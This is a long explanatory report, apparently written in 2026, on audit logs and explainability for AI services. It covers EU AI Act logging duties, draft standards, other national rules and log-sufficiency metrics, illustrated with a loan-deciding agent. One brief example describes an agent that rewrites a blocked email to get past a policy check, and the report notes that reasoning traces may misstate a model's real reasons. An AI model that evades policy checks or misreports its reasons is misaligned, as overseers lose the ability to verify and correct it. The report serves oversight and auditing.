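# Audit trails and explainability as a condition for selling AI services

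## What does it mean to require audit trails and explanations from an AI service?

A monitoring condition is a rule that a company may offer an AI service only if others can check what the service does. It usually requires that the service keep records of its own operation while it runs, and that someone be able to explain its decisions to the people entitled to ask about them. The idea is older than AI. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that audits (systematic, independent evaluations against set standards) have long counted as proof of good management in finance, health and education. AI auditing is much newer and still lacks standard tools and metrics.

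### Licence, product rule, purchasing requirement, contract term

A government or a customer can require audit trails and explanations from an AI service in four ways. These differ mainly in who checks, when they check, and what happens to a company that fails.

A licence is the strictest condition, because an authority has to approve the service before the company may sell it. The United States has no licensing statute for AI models, and the executive order of 2 June 2026 on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created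 a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but its reading is plausible. As of October, the administration had not published the framework behind its reviews (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so outsiders cannot tell whether it requires logs or explanations. A more open design may be possible. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that frontier development and deployment can be limited in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

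A product rule, by contrast, sets requirements for a whole class of products, and any company that meets them may sell. The main example is the EU's AI Act, which requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, to support automatic logging. This duty starts on 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, according to Zhao (2026) in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Before putting such a system on the market, the company that develops it (the "provider") must have a conformity assessment done, register the system in an EU database and attach the CE mark. In some cases a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state designates, carries out the assessment.

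In a purchasing requirement, a large buyer sets out what it will accept from every seller. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US federal government, published a draft clause in March 2026. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a contractor would have to give the government a means of oversight and traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct from logs how a system was working at a given time. A system that reasons, retrieves documents or acts as an agent would have to summarise its intermediate steps, explain why it routed a request to a particular model, and link to its sources. The government could suspend use of a system until the contractor had dealt with performance problems. GSA revised the text in June but kept the traceability tools, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). On 1 October, Will (2026) reported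 in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency had issued its policy ahead of formal rulemaking. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the policy would take effect on 19 October.

The GSA drafts also exposed a difficulty that affects every form of the condition, which is that many sellers build on another company's model. The March draft made the contractor responsible for that company's compliance. According to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the June revision let the contractor rely on terms passed down the supply chain or on an attestation that the other company had implemented them. The buyer's only assurance may then be a signed statement from a company it has no contract with.

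A contract term binds only the two parties who agree to it. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a working document without official status, but they show how much a contract can contain. The supplier must keep the logs under its control for the length of the agreement and hand them over at the end. The buyer may audit once a calendar year and after any substantial modification, may appoint an independent auditor, and may publish the conclusions. A supplier that misses the deadline for fixing defects is in default. Real-time access to the logs and a duty to help explain individual decisions to the people they affect are both optional. The fullest version of that duty extends to source code and data sets.

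These forms overlap in practice. The Commission's logging clause repeats the AI Act's wording almost exactly, so a public body that uses it can already obtain by contract the logging that the Act will not require for another year.

### How an agent works and where its log comes from

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what text should follow, one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no line of code contains a rule such as "decline if debts exceed half of income". An engineer therefore cannot find the reason for an answer by reading the code, as one often could with older decision software.

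By itself, a model only produces text. An agent is an AI system that also takes actions, using an ordinary program called a harness. The harness gives the model its instructions and a list of available tools. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a short, structured request that names the tool and supplies the details, such as a database query or the recipient and body of an email. The harness runs the request, adds the result to the model's input text, and lets the model continue. This loop repeats until the model writes a final answer or the harness stops it.

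The harness usually writes the log as well, so the record of an agent's actions normally comes from software that belongs to the company running the agent.

Many models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before answering. The model generates this trace in the same way as all its other text. The trace influences what follows, but it isn't guaranteed to mention every factor that mattered, even though it can read like a transcript of the decision.

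### A declined loan

Suppose an online lender uses an agent to decide on small loans. The lender bought access to a language model from another company and added its own instructions, including its credit policy. The harness passes an application to the model, which writes a tool call for the applicant's file at a credit bureau. The file shows high existing debts and one missed payment. The model writes a reasoning trace, then a tool call that marks the application as declined, then another that emails the applicant. The email gives the missed payment as the reason.

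*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) begins with a similar case. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends an email, and the next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. According to the paper, in most deployed agent systems nobody can say with confidence what happened, whether the system complied with policy, or who was responsible.

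In the loan case, five parties want different things from the record. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The model company acts as the provider, although a lender that builds its own credit system around a bought model may become a provider too. The applicant is the affected person. The regulator is the public authority that enforces the rules on lending or AI. The auditor is a person or body, independent of both companies, that checks the system against stated criteria.

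| Party | Question about the decline | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why did the lender turn me down, and is its information about me correct? | The reason, and the data behind it |
| Lender | Did the agent follow the credit policy in force that day? | The policy version, the bureau file and every tool call |
| Model company | Did the model malfunction, or did the lender's instructions or the bureau's data produce this result? | The exact model version, with its full input and output |
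| Regulator | Does the lender treat applicants lawfully across all its decisions? | Comparable records of many applications |
| Auditor | Does the evidence support what the lender claims about its agent? | Records that the lender did not write, alongside those it did |

No single party holds the full record. The lender has the harness log, the bureau has a record of the query, the email service has a record of the delivery, and the applicant has only an email. The model company may be the only one that knows exactly which version of the model answered.

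Companies also run internal audits, which can catch faults early. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders tend not to find these audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

### Logs, explanations, transparency and auditability

A log is a record of events that a system writes automatically while it runs. An audit trail is a set of linked logs from which someone who was not present can reconstruct what happened. For the loan, a shared reference number might link the harness log, the bureau's record and the email service's record, so that a reader knows all three concern the same application.

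An explanation gives the reason for an outcome. It is faithful if it names what actually produced the output, whether or not it sounds convincing. Transparency is how much information about a system is disclosed, and to whom. A lender could be quite transparent, telling every applicant that an AI system makes the decision and publishing a description of it, and still keep no logs. A system is auditable if an outsider can reach a verdict on it.

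Verma and colleagues observe that people often confuse these ideas, and stress that a system need not be inherently transparent or explainable to be auditable. One of their examples is COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial bias in it by comparing its scores with what defendants later did, without needing the company's formula.

Nian and colleagues draw a further line between accountability, which is the goal, auditability, which makes the goal reachable, and auditing, which is the work of reconstructing and judging what a system did. They write the result of an audit as a verdict with five parts:

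V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it took place, ν is the finding ("comply" or "violate") under a stated policy, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is the guarantee that nobody has altered the record. For the loan, s is the decline and c includes the bureau query that came before it. If the log omits a field that the policy test needs, such as the applicant's income, ν has no value and the answer is "undecidable", however many other events the log contains.

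None of the five parts is a reason for the decision, so a lender could get a clean verdict of this kind on every decision and still be unable to explain a decision to an applicant who asks.

A perfect log of the decline shows only what went into the model and what came out. It contains the application, the bureau file, the tool calls and the email, each with the correct time. The bureau file shows two things that count against the applicant, high debts and a missed payment, but a reader can't tell from the log which of them led to the decline, or whether either did. The application also contains a home address, and a model can respond to a postcode without mentioning it.

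The email is polite and specific, and it gives the missed payment as the reason. But if the log shows that the bureau query timed out and the model never received a file, that reason is false, and the email alone could not have revealed this. A log can refute an explanation by showing that the supposed cause was absent, but a log that fits the explanation does not prove it, because other causes may fit equally well.

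Some audit logs are designed to include the reasons for an agent's actions. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) describes an audit trail that should capture why the agent decided to act as well as what it did, including its reasoning chain. The accompanying sample code records the time, session, function name and phase, plus the error message when something fails, but not the agent's reason for acting. Adding the reasoning trace would be fairly easy and useful, but it would be the model's own account of its decision, which would still need checking. The summaries in GSA's March draft would need checking too, because the draft has the AI system itself produce them.

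### Specification, verification and scale

A monitoring condition is worth imposing only if the parties can specify it, an outsider can verify compliance, and the arrangement works at the scale of the real service.

It is hard to specify a claim that an audit can check. Zhao holds that a claim about an agent is auditable only when it fixes the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" fails this test, and so does a more concrete statement such as "a person approves every external email". To make the second claim checkable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments, sent to outside addresses in March, under version 3 of a named policy. Our lender might similarly replace "we always consult the bureau" with "for every application declined in March, the bureau's log shows a completed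 query before the decline". A complete log with no such query for one of those applications would contradict this claim, while a missing log would leave it undecided. Existing law is vague by this standard. The AI Act requires logs without stating which records would settle a given claim, and Verma and colleagues find no specific guidance in it on how to achieve explainability for an audit.

Verification means that the outsider does not have to take the company's word. Logs are hard to verify when the company writes them itself. If the lender's own software keeps the only record and leaves out a declined application, the record misleads even if every remaining entry is accurate. Explanations are hard to verify because a false reason can read exactly like a true one, so a reviewer needs some way to test the model as well as read its explanation.

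Writing audit records seems to add little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds when they checked each action before it ran and stored a tamper-evident record of it, meaning one in which later changes are detectable. Reviewing the records takes much longer. A loan officer could review one declined application in an afternoon using the credit bureau file and the lending policy, but a service with millions of users makes far more decisions than any staff could examine that way. An auditor therefore has to rely on samples, automated checks, or other AI systems, and the condition has to state how many decisions someone will examine and who chooses them.

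## Which laws already require AI services to keep logs?

The EU's AI Act contains the most developed logging duty of the laws compared here, but no company has to comply with it before December 2027. Rules in China, South Korea and California already require some AI companies to keep records. Those rules concern network logs, safety paperwork and personnel files, and they cover an AI agent's actions only in part.

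### How the AI Act's logging duty works

Four articles of the EU AI Act set out the logging duty. Article 12 requires providers to build high-risk systems that can record logs, Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep those logs, and Article 72 covers their use after the system is sold.

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logging has to capture events relevant for:

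- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose;
- the provider's own monitoring of the system once it is on the market;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

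Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists the purposes that logs must serve, and a provider has to work out for itself which events serve them. The article does not mention prompts, tool calls, model versions or reasons.

It lists specific fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which picks people out at a distance by, for example, comparing their faces with a database. At a minimum, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. If the system fails to recognise someone who is in the database, the log need not contain the image it missed, so an investigator could study false matches but not missed ones.

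Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep automatically generated logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and similar institutions keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. Both articles appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the current Act.

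Each company has to keep only the logs under its control, which matters a lot for agents. The online lender from the earlier example is probably both provider and deployer, because the Act's definition of a provider includes a company that develops a system and puts it into service for its own use under its own name. In that case, neither article covers the model company's records, including its record of which model version answered. However, Article 25(4) requires a company that supplies a model or tool for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A careful lender would use that agreement to get the model version with every response.

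Article 12 requires a system that can log, and Articles 19 and 26(6) require companies to keep whatever logs it generates. Another weakness, on a literal reading, is that none of the three expressly requires a deployer to leave logging switched on. The instructions for use largely fix this, because deployers must follow them and Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

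The Act's six-month period for keeping logs is short compared with the ten years for which a provider must keep its technical documentation. An investigator who arrives in the second year might find a full description of how the system should have worked but no record of what it did. The period is a minimum, though, and a lender that makes five-year loans would struggle to argue that six months suits the purpose of its system.

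Article 72 requires post-market monitoring: the provider must collect and review experience from the system's use to find out whether it needs correcting. Much of that experience comes from deployers, who must monitor the system under Article 26(5) and pass relevant information to the provider. If they have reason to think that normal use may present a risk, they must also tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use. If the lender found in its logs that refusals in one district doubled on the day a new model version was introduced, it would have to consider stopping the agent as deployer and find the cause as provider. An authority can also obtain the provider's logs on a reasoned request.

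### Which services have to comply

The four articles apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift, if that law requires an independent body to assess the product. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, marking exams, deciding on public benefits, policing, border control and assisting judges. Annex III also covers assessing individuals' creditworthiness, so the lender's agent falls under the logging duty. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never a system that profiles people. A company outside the EU must also comply if people use its system's output inside the EU.

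Article 12 does not apply to most general chatbots, however many people use them for recipes, translations or help with essays, because their intended purpose is not on the list. Their providers do have other duties. Since 2 December 2026, for instance, they have had to mark generated text and images as artificial, even when the output comes from older systems. That duty does not create a record of the system's operation.

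The same model can therefore need logs in one service and not in another. The agent that declines applications for the lender needs an Article 12 log, but a chatbot on the lender's website that explains what an interest rate is does not need one.

The hardest cases arise when a business gives a general chatbot a listed use, such as ranking job applicants. Article 25 makes that business the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow, but it may be unable to build logs into software that someone else runs. The original provider normally has to supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the chatbot's terms of use might therefore be enough to leave the business responsible for logs it cannot produce.

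### New dates, same articles

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the Annex III uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the Annex III duties to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The delay in effect applies to Article 72 too, although it is in a different chapter of the Act, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start on the same new dates.

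A system already on the market by 2 December 2027, the postponed start date, comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A lender that launched its agent in November 2027 could run it without Article 12 logs until it made such a change. Companies that build on bought models replace them often, so whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change is likely to be disputed. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line.

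The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus's changes more cosmetic than real and concludes that the EU only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thought it demanded too little could make the same criticism of how the Omnibus treated the logging articles.

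The Act has also changed in some smaller ways. For AI in regulated products, the European Commission must specify by August 2027 where it will limit the Act's requirements because product law already gives equal protection. It may limit Articles 12 and 19, among others, but not the deployer's duty in Article 26. Machinery moves to its own law, and the Commission must add requirements to that law that reflect the AI Act's, including Article 19. The original Article 72 called for a binding template for the monitoring plan, but the Commission now has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first companies need it, to issue guidance with a voluntary template.

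### Draft standards for what to log

The three purposes are not detailed enough for an engineer to build a logging system from. The EU leaves the detail to voluntary technical standards. Once the Official Journal cites a standard, a product that conforms to it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

Two draft standards cover logging. *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), closely follows Article 12 of the EU AI Act. It refers to the other draft, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which is an international standard and more technical. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) describes this as a deliberate division of labour, in which the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one ties it to the Act.

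The European draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can use it to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This test is fairly modest, and the lender's log could pass it by showing that the agent was the approved version and was doing credit assessments. The definition also covers only the needs of the authority and the provider, not those of the applicant or an independent auditor.

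The same draft defines an event as any change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. This is the most useful line in the draft for an agent. If the credit bureau never replies, a simple logger might write nothing, but under this definition the missing reply is an event. Most of the draft's own examples suit factory equipment, such as a temperature reading or a device that switches off, but they also include changes in accuracy, security status and data quality.

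It then groups the events to log by their use. Some help analyze hazardous situations, others indicate a possible substantial modification, and the rest support post-market monitoring or help the deployer monitor the system. A provider has to identify the hazardous situations, decide how much traceability the system needs, and reassess over time which events to log.

A table in the draft links the type of harm to extra requirements. Where a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could be much longer than the Act's six months. Harm here includes interference with a person's fundamental rights, including economic interference, whether or not the person is aware of it. Discrimination in lending, for example, may show up only across several years of decisions. The lender itself assesses whether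 such harm is irreversible, and if it decides that it is, it must keep its logs for years.

ISO/IEC's draft says that log entries should carry timestamps and, where technically feasible, appear in the order in which the events happened. Entries can also include an identifier for the source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a mark of severity. The system must make it possible to trace connections between events, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. Risk also determines which events to detect and which of those to log. The introduction says that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. This is awkward because the standard is meant to support a law that requires logging to be in place before sale.

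The German engineering association VDE summarised the later clauses of the standard in *EU AI Act* (2025). Routine operation, automated monitoring or human intervention can trigger logging. The log must record error messages, their severity and the system's response, including retries, fallbacks, user notices and escalation. It includes user identities where privacy permits. The standard provides a sample data structure but does not require a fixed one, so two lenders could both comply and still give a regulator logs that no single program can compare.

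On 5 June 2026, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that the European standard had reached enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment on it. Neither appears to have been published since. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, lists the German version of ISO/IEC 24970 as work in progress. CEN's catalogue entry for the European draft shows that it entered enquiry more than fifteen months late and gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date, which would leave companies six months to apply the standard.

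The logging standard could come out sooner if it uses a temporary measure that CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted, which lets AI standards skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. Any comments would wait for the next version, so the first edition might contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out. At least one related standard, EN 18286 on quality management for providers of high-risk systems, is ready. The British standards body BSI published it in July 2026, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*.

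### What the lender's agent would have to log

Applied to the declined loan, Article 12 and the two drafts lead to roughly the following list.

| Event | What the entry would hold | Purpose under Article 12 |
|---|---|---|
| An application arrives | Time, reference number and the data the agent received | Deployer's monitoring |
| The agent queries the credit bureau | The query, and the file that came back or the fact that none did | Identifying risk |
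| The query fails and the agent carries on | The error, any retries, the fallback and whether a person was told | Identifying risk |
| The agent declines the application | The outcome, with the versions of the model and the credit policy | Identifying risk; deployer's monitoring |
| The agent emails the applicant | Time, recipient and text | Deployer's monitoring |
| A loan officer reverses the decision | Who did so, when, and the new outcome | Deployer's monitoring; monitoring after sale |
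| Someone changes the model, the instructions or the credit policy | The old and new versions and the time of the change | Identifying a substantial modification |
| Automated checks find bias, drift in the model's behaviour or an attempt to manipulate it | The measurement and the applications affected | Identifying risk; monitoring after sale |

This list is an interpretation of general wording, and a lender could defend a shorter one. What it must log depends on its risk analysis. If the lender never identifies discrimination by postcode as a hazard, the drafts give it little reason to record that the model received a postcode. The log would then lack the field that an investigator of discrimination most needs, and the lender might still conform to the standard.

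Neither Article 12 nor the published clauses of the drafts mention the agent's reasoning trace, although ISO/IEC's draft would allow it as part of an entry's data.

### China, South Korea and California

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires network operators to record the operating state of their networks and any security incidents, and to keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The term "network operators" is broad enough to include practically any online AI service. The minimum period is the same as the EU's, but the rule's purpose is network security, and a company can comply without recording its model's answers. A narrower rule has applied to AI-generated content since September 2025. A provider may give a user content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the provider must then keep logs that identify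 the recipient, also for at least six months.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, applies stricter duties to "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening and hiring. A company offering such a system must prepare and keep documents showing what it did to make the system safe and reliable. A regulator could use these documents to check whether a lender had a plan for human oversight, but the documents don't have to record what happened to any one loan application. The Act leaves the details of these measures to a presidential decree.

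California's rule covers only employment, but it comes closest to requiring a record of individual decisions. Under civil rights regulations in force since 1 October 2025, employers must keep an automated decision system's inputs and outputs, and any data used to customise the system for them, for four years. That is eight times the EU minimum, and it suits discrimination claims, which often depend on comparing many applicants. The duty applies to the employer and covers data about decisions, so the records may omit an agent's intermediate steps. The rule would not apply to our lender's credit decisions, but it would apply if the lender used a similar agent to screen job applicants in California.

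None of these laws expressly requires a company to log every tool call or the exact model version behind each decision, though a company could hardly achieve the traceability in CEN's draft without recording the version. None requires the log to include the model's reasons. All of them allow the company to write and store the records itself, without anyone else holding a copy.

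## What must a log record before anyone can reconstruct what the AI did?

Nian and colleagues give measures for each of the five parts of their verdict, and a regulator or buyer could write these measures into a monitoring condition. Four of the parts depend on what the log contains: the action, its context, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible. The fifth, trust in the evidence, depends on protections such as hash chains and signatures.

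### What did the agent do?

Nian and colleagues count only "policy-relevant" actions, such as tool calls, database queries, file operations, approvals and handovers to another agent. Someone has to list these actions in advance for each service. If the lender writes the list, it can improve its score by leaving out awkward actions.

Suppose the lender's agent takes ten relevant actions on one application:

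1. It retrieves the credit policy.
2. It queries the credit bureau, and the query times out.
3. It queries the bureau again and receives the file.
4. It asks a second agent to run a fraud check.
5. It calculates what the applicant can afford.
6. It compares the result with the limits in the policy.
7. It marks the application as declined.
8. It saves a draft email.
9. It sends the email.
10. It updates the customer's record.

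The log has entries for eight of them and omits the repeated bureau query and the fraud check. The action coverage rate (ACR) is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all:

ACR = logged relevant actions ÷ all relevant actions = 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8

An entry may still be too thin to use. If the log shows that the agent queried a database but omits the query and the answer, the action counts towards coverage and yet nobody can reconstruct it. Record fidelity (RF) measures how much of each logged action survives. Suppose each of the eight actions needs five fields, namely the time, the tool, the arguments, the result and the identity of the caller. That makes forty fields, of which the log has thirty:

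RF = surviving fields ÷ needed fields = 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75

Strictly, RF is the average of the eight separate fractions, which equals the pooled figure here because every action needs the same number of fields.

A condition that only set a coverage target would be easy to meet with useless entries. A log that recorded each of ten tool calls only as "tool called" would have perfect coverage and almost no fidelity. The log in the example supplies thirty of the fifty fields needed for a full reconstruction, or 60%.

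Neither measure weights actions by importance. Losing the update to the customer's record would reduce the lender's coverage as much as losing the repeated bureau query. But without the repeated query, a reader would see a failed request followed by a decline and wrongly conclude that the agent never had the bureau's file.

### In what context did it act?

Nian and colleagues divide a run into phases, such as a retry or an approval, and check whether the log shows each one. The lender's run has six phases: gathering data (actions 1 and 2), the retry (3), the handover (4), assessment (5 and 6), the decision (7) and notification (8 to 10). The log shows four of them.

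Lifecycle phase coverage (LPC) = observed phases ÷ all phases = 4 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67

Gap burden (GB) = total length of the unobserved phases = 2 steps

Gap burden is useful because phases differ in length, so a log that shows nine phases out of ten could be missing one step or a thousand.

A log can record an action accurately and still omit the context needed to interpret it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the text, and a person approves the second version. A log containing only the final email would look the same whether the agent had followed the rules or evaded them.

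A missing phase is also ambiguous, because a log without an approval may mean that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase. In the lender's case, the harness could write "approval not requested", which an auditor can interpret more safely than a missing entry.

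### Did it break a rule?

Suppose the lender's policy is "no decline without human approval". This is a structural rule, meaning one that a program can check against a log. To check it, an auditor needs to know the outcome, who approved it and when, but the lender's log has no approval field.

Proposition 1 in the paper covers this case. Let F be the set of fields that a rule π needs, and let S be the set of steps whose records could help to decide it. If some field f in F is missing from the records of every step in S, then

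π(log) = ⊥

where ⊥ means "undecidable". The proof is short. The rule is decidable only if the records of S together contain every field in F, and they do not contain f.

Whether the lender logs ten actions or ten million, the auditor can neither confirm compliance nor find a violation, because a loan officer might have approved every decline by telephone, or none of them. Nian and colleagues concede that this result is not deep, and it follows almost directly from their definition of "decidable". It is still useful to anyone drafting a condition, because it shows that adding one field can settle a question that no number of extra log entries could. The field has to exist before the decision, since later analysis cannot restore something that nobody recorded. The officer's calendar or testimony might still settle the matter, but the auditor would then be relying on evidence from outside the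 log.

The structural policy decidability rate (SPDR) is the share of rules for which compliance can be checked from the log. If the lender has five such rules and all but the approval rule can be checked, SPDR is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Audit detection latency is the time between a violation and when the log contains enough information to reveal it. If the agent wrongly declines someone on Monday and the approvals reach the log on Friday, the latency is four days.

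The framework so far covers only structural rules. It does not cover rules that require judgement about meaning, such as "The email must not reveal anything that could identify another customer". Many legal duties require this kind of judgement, including much of discrimination law, so a high SPDR would not show that an auditor could check whether the lender complied with the law.

### Who was responsible?

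Responsibility for an action usually runs along a chain. For example, a loan officer starts an agent, the agent calls an email service, and the service sends a message. Attribution completeness (AC) is the share of relevant actions for which the log shows the whole chain. Attribution chain depth (ACD) is the average number of links the log shows, counting back from whatever carried out the action.

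Suppose each of the ten actions has a chain of three links. The log shows all three links for six actions, one link for two, and none for the two it omits.

AC = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6

ACD = (6 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0) ÷ 10 = 2.0

When several agents jointly cause an outcome, the auditor has to recover a network of influences, which is harder than following a single line.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if every main measure, including how well the log is protected, reaches a threshold chosen for that deployment. They don't explain how to set the thresholds, which makes the definition hard to use as a legal test. Averages could also hide the one gap that matters, as the approval rule shows. A regulator would probably do better to list the questions it expects to ask and require the fields needed to answer them.

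### The fields a sufficient log needs

Several recent designs also start from the questions a record must answer. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), each record shows who acted, on what, under what authority and policy, and with what outcome. The table below combines that approach with the fields found necessary in other designs and experiments.

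| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Case number on every entry | Which entries concern this application? |
| Time and sequence number | In what order did things happen, and is an entry missing? |
| Model version and settings | Which model produced this output? |
| System instructions and credit policy, with versions | What instructions and rules did the agent have that day? |
| Input exactly as the model received it | What did the model have to work with? |
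| Retrieved documents, with versions | What outside material could have influenced the result? |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | What did the agent do, and what came back? |
| Errors, retries and fallbacks | Did the run depart from the normal route? |
| Approval, or a note that nobody sought one | Did a person authorise this, and when? |
| Delegation, with the task and the authority granted | Who asked whom to do what? |
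| Final outcome | Did the action actually take place? |

The log needs to record the exact input sent to the model, because a lender may alter documents before passing them to it. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a consumer-credit service whose software extracted selected fields from each applicant's documents and removed personal details before calling the model. An auditor who had only the original documents would overestimate how much information the model received.

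Version numbers are useful only if the auditor can look up which version should have applied. In the same service, the compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score. The new policy was still waiting for a human reviewer's sign-off, so the agent kept using the old one and demanded checks that the institution no longer required. The service's own monitoring missed this, but internal audit noticed it. Zhao extends the point to the whole system, arguing that a run's record must identify the model, the tool definitions and each control, including the approval gate, and that all of them must match what was in force to show that the deployed agent is the documented one. Zhao notes that a 2026 draft on documentation from NIST, the US standards agency, covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work.

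A log needs separate fields for permission and outcome because a permitted action may never happen. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a program that checks each tool call against policy and records its decision before replying. Each record holds the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and a unique operation number. Shaw sent 155,946 requests while deliberately causing crashes, network failures and other faults. In 287 cases the program recorded a decision but the agent's side received no answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after a two-second deadline. An auditor who assumed that every allowed call was carried out could have counted actions that never ran.

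*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record of one agent delegating a task to another. It contains identifying numbers for the whole workflow, the current task and the task that led to it, along with the identities of both agents, the permissions granted and the outcome. The two task numbers let an investigator trace the fraud check back to the lender's agent.

Outputs are the easiest thing to log, but outputs alone are a poor basis for finding the cause of a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts labelled the component responsible for each failure and the step at which it became inevitable. An AI investigator with the full record named the right component in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs, those figures fell to 56% and 19%. With the description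 of the system also removed, they fell to 54% and 17%.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) reports a more extreme result from 312 artificial runs. In 216 of them, Zhu and Pu planted an error in which one component selected a valid but wrong record and the damage appeared only later. When five language models examined logs containing only the generic fields that common monitoring formats support, they recognised almost every failure but located its origin at most 0.5% of the time. With full logs, they located it in 34% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Removing just the fields that showed which item each component had selected reduced the success rate to zero for all five. The study covers one family of planted errors, so the exact figures may not carry over to real services. But the lender could easily face the same problem. If its agent retrieved the file of another applicant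 with the same name, every call would succeed, and a log that recorded only this would look normal.

Even with the full record, Chen and colleagues' investigator identified the right step less than a third of the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) accordingly separates logging, which preserves evidence, from attribution, which is a claim that one action changed the result. Re-running the system with altered inputs raised the success rate in Chen and colleagues' tests to 33%. An auditor can attempt this only if the old model, instructions and tools are still available, and recording their version numbers does not ensure that they are.

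### Should the log keep the reasoning trace?

A reasoning trace can show things that tool calls do not. The lender's agent might write that it is treating a disputed payment as a missed one, or that it considered a smaller loan and rejected it. A trace can also show how a retrieved document affected the agent's plan. Running the agent again may produce a different trace, so the original has to be saved before any dispute arises.

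A trace may not name the real cause of a decision. It may also repeat sensitive details from the application. The model company may withhold the full trace and return only a summary, in which case the summary is all the lender can store.

Zhu and Pu's result suggests a compromise. Their models could not do without a plain record of what each component had selected. This record should be compulsory, and a harness can store it without any reasoning text. The lender could log that the agent chose bureau file 4471 and policy rule 12, and an auditor could check both against other records. The reasoning trace is also worth keeping where it is available, as long as the log labels it as text that the model wrote, because an auditor can use it to decide what to test. The lender could perhaps keep the trace for a shorter time and with tighter access.

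### When one decision crosses several companies

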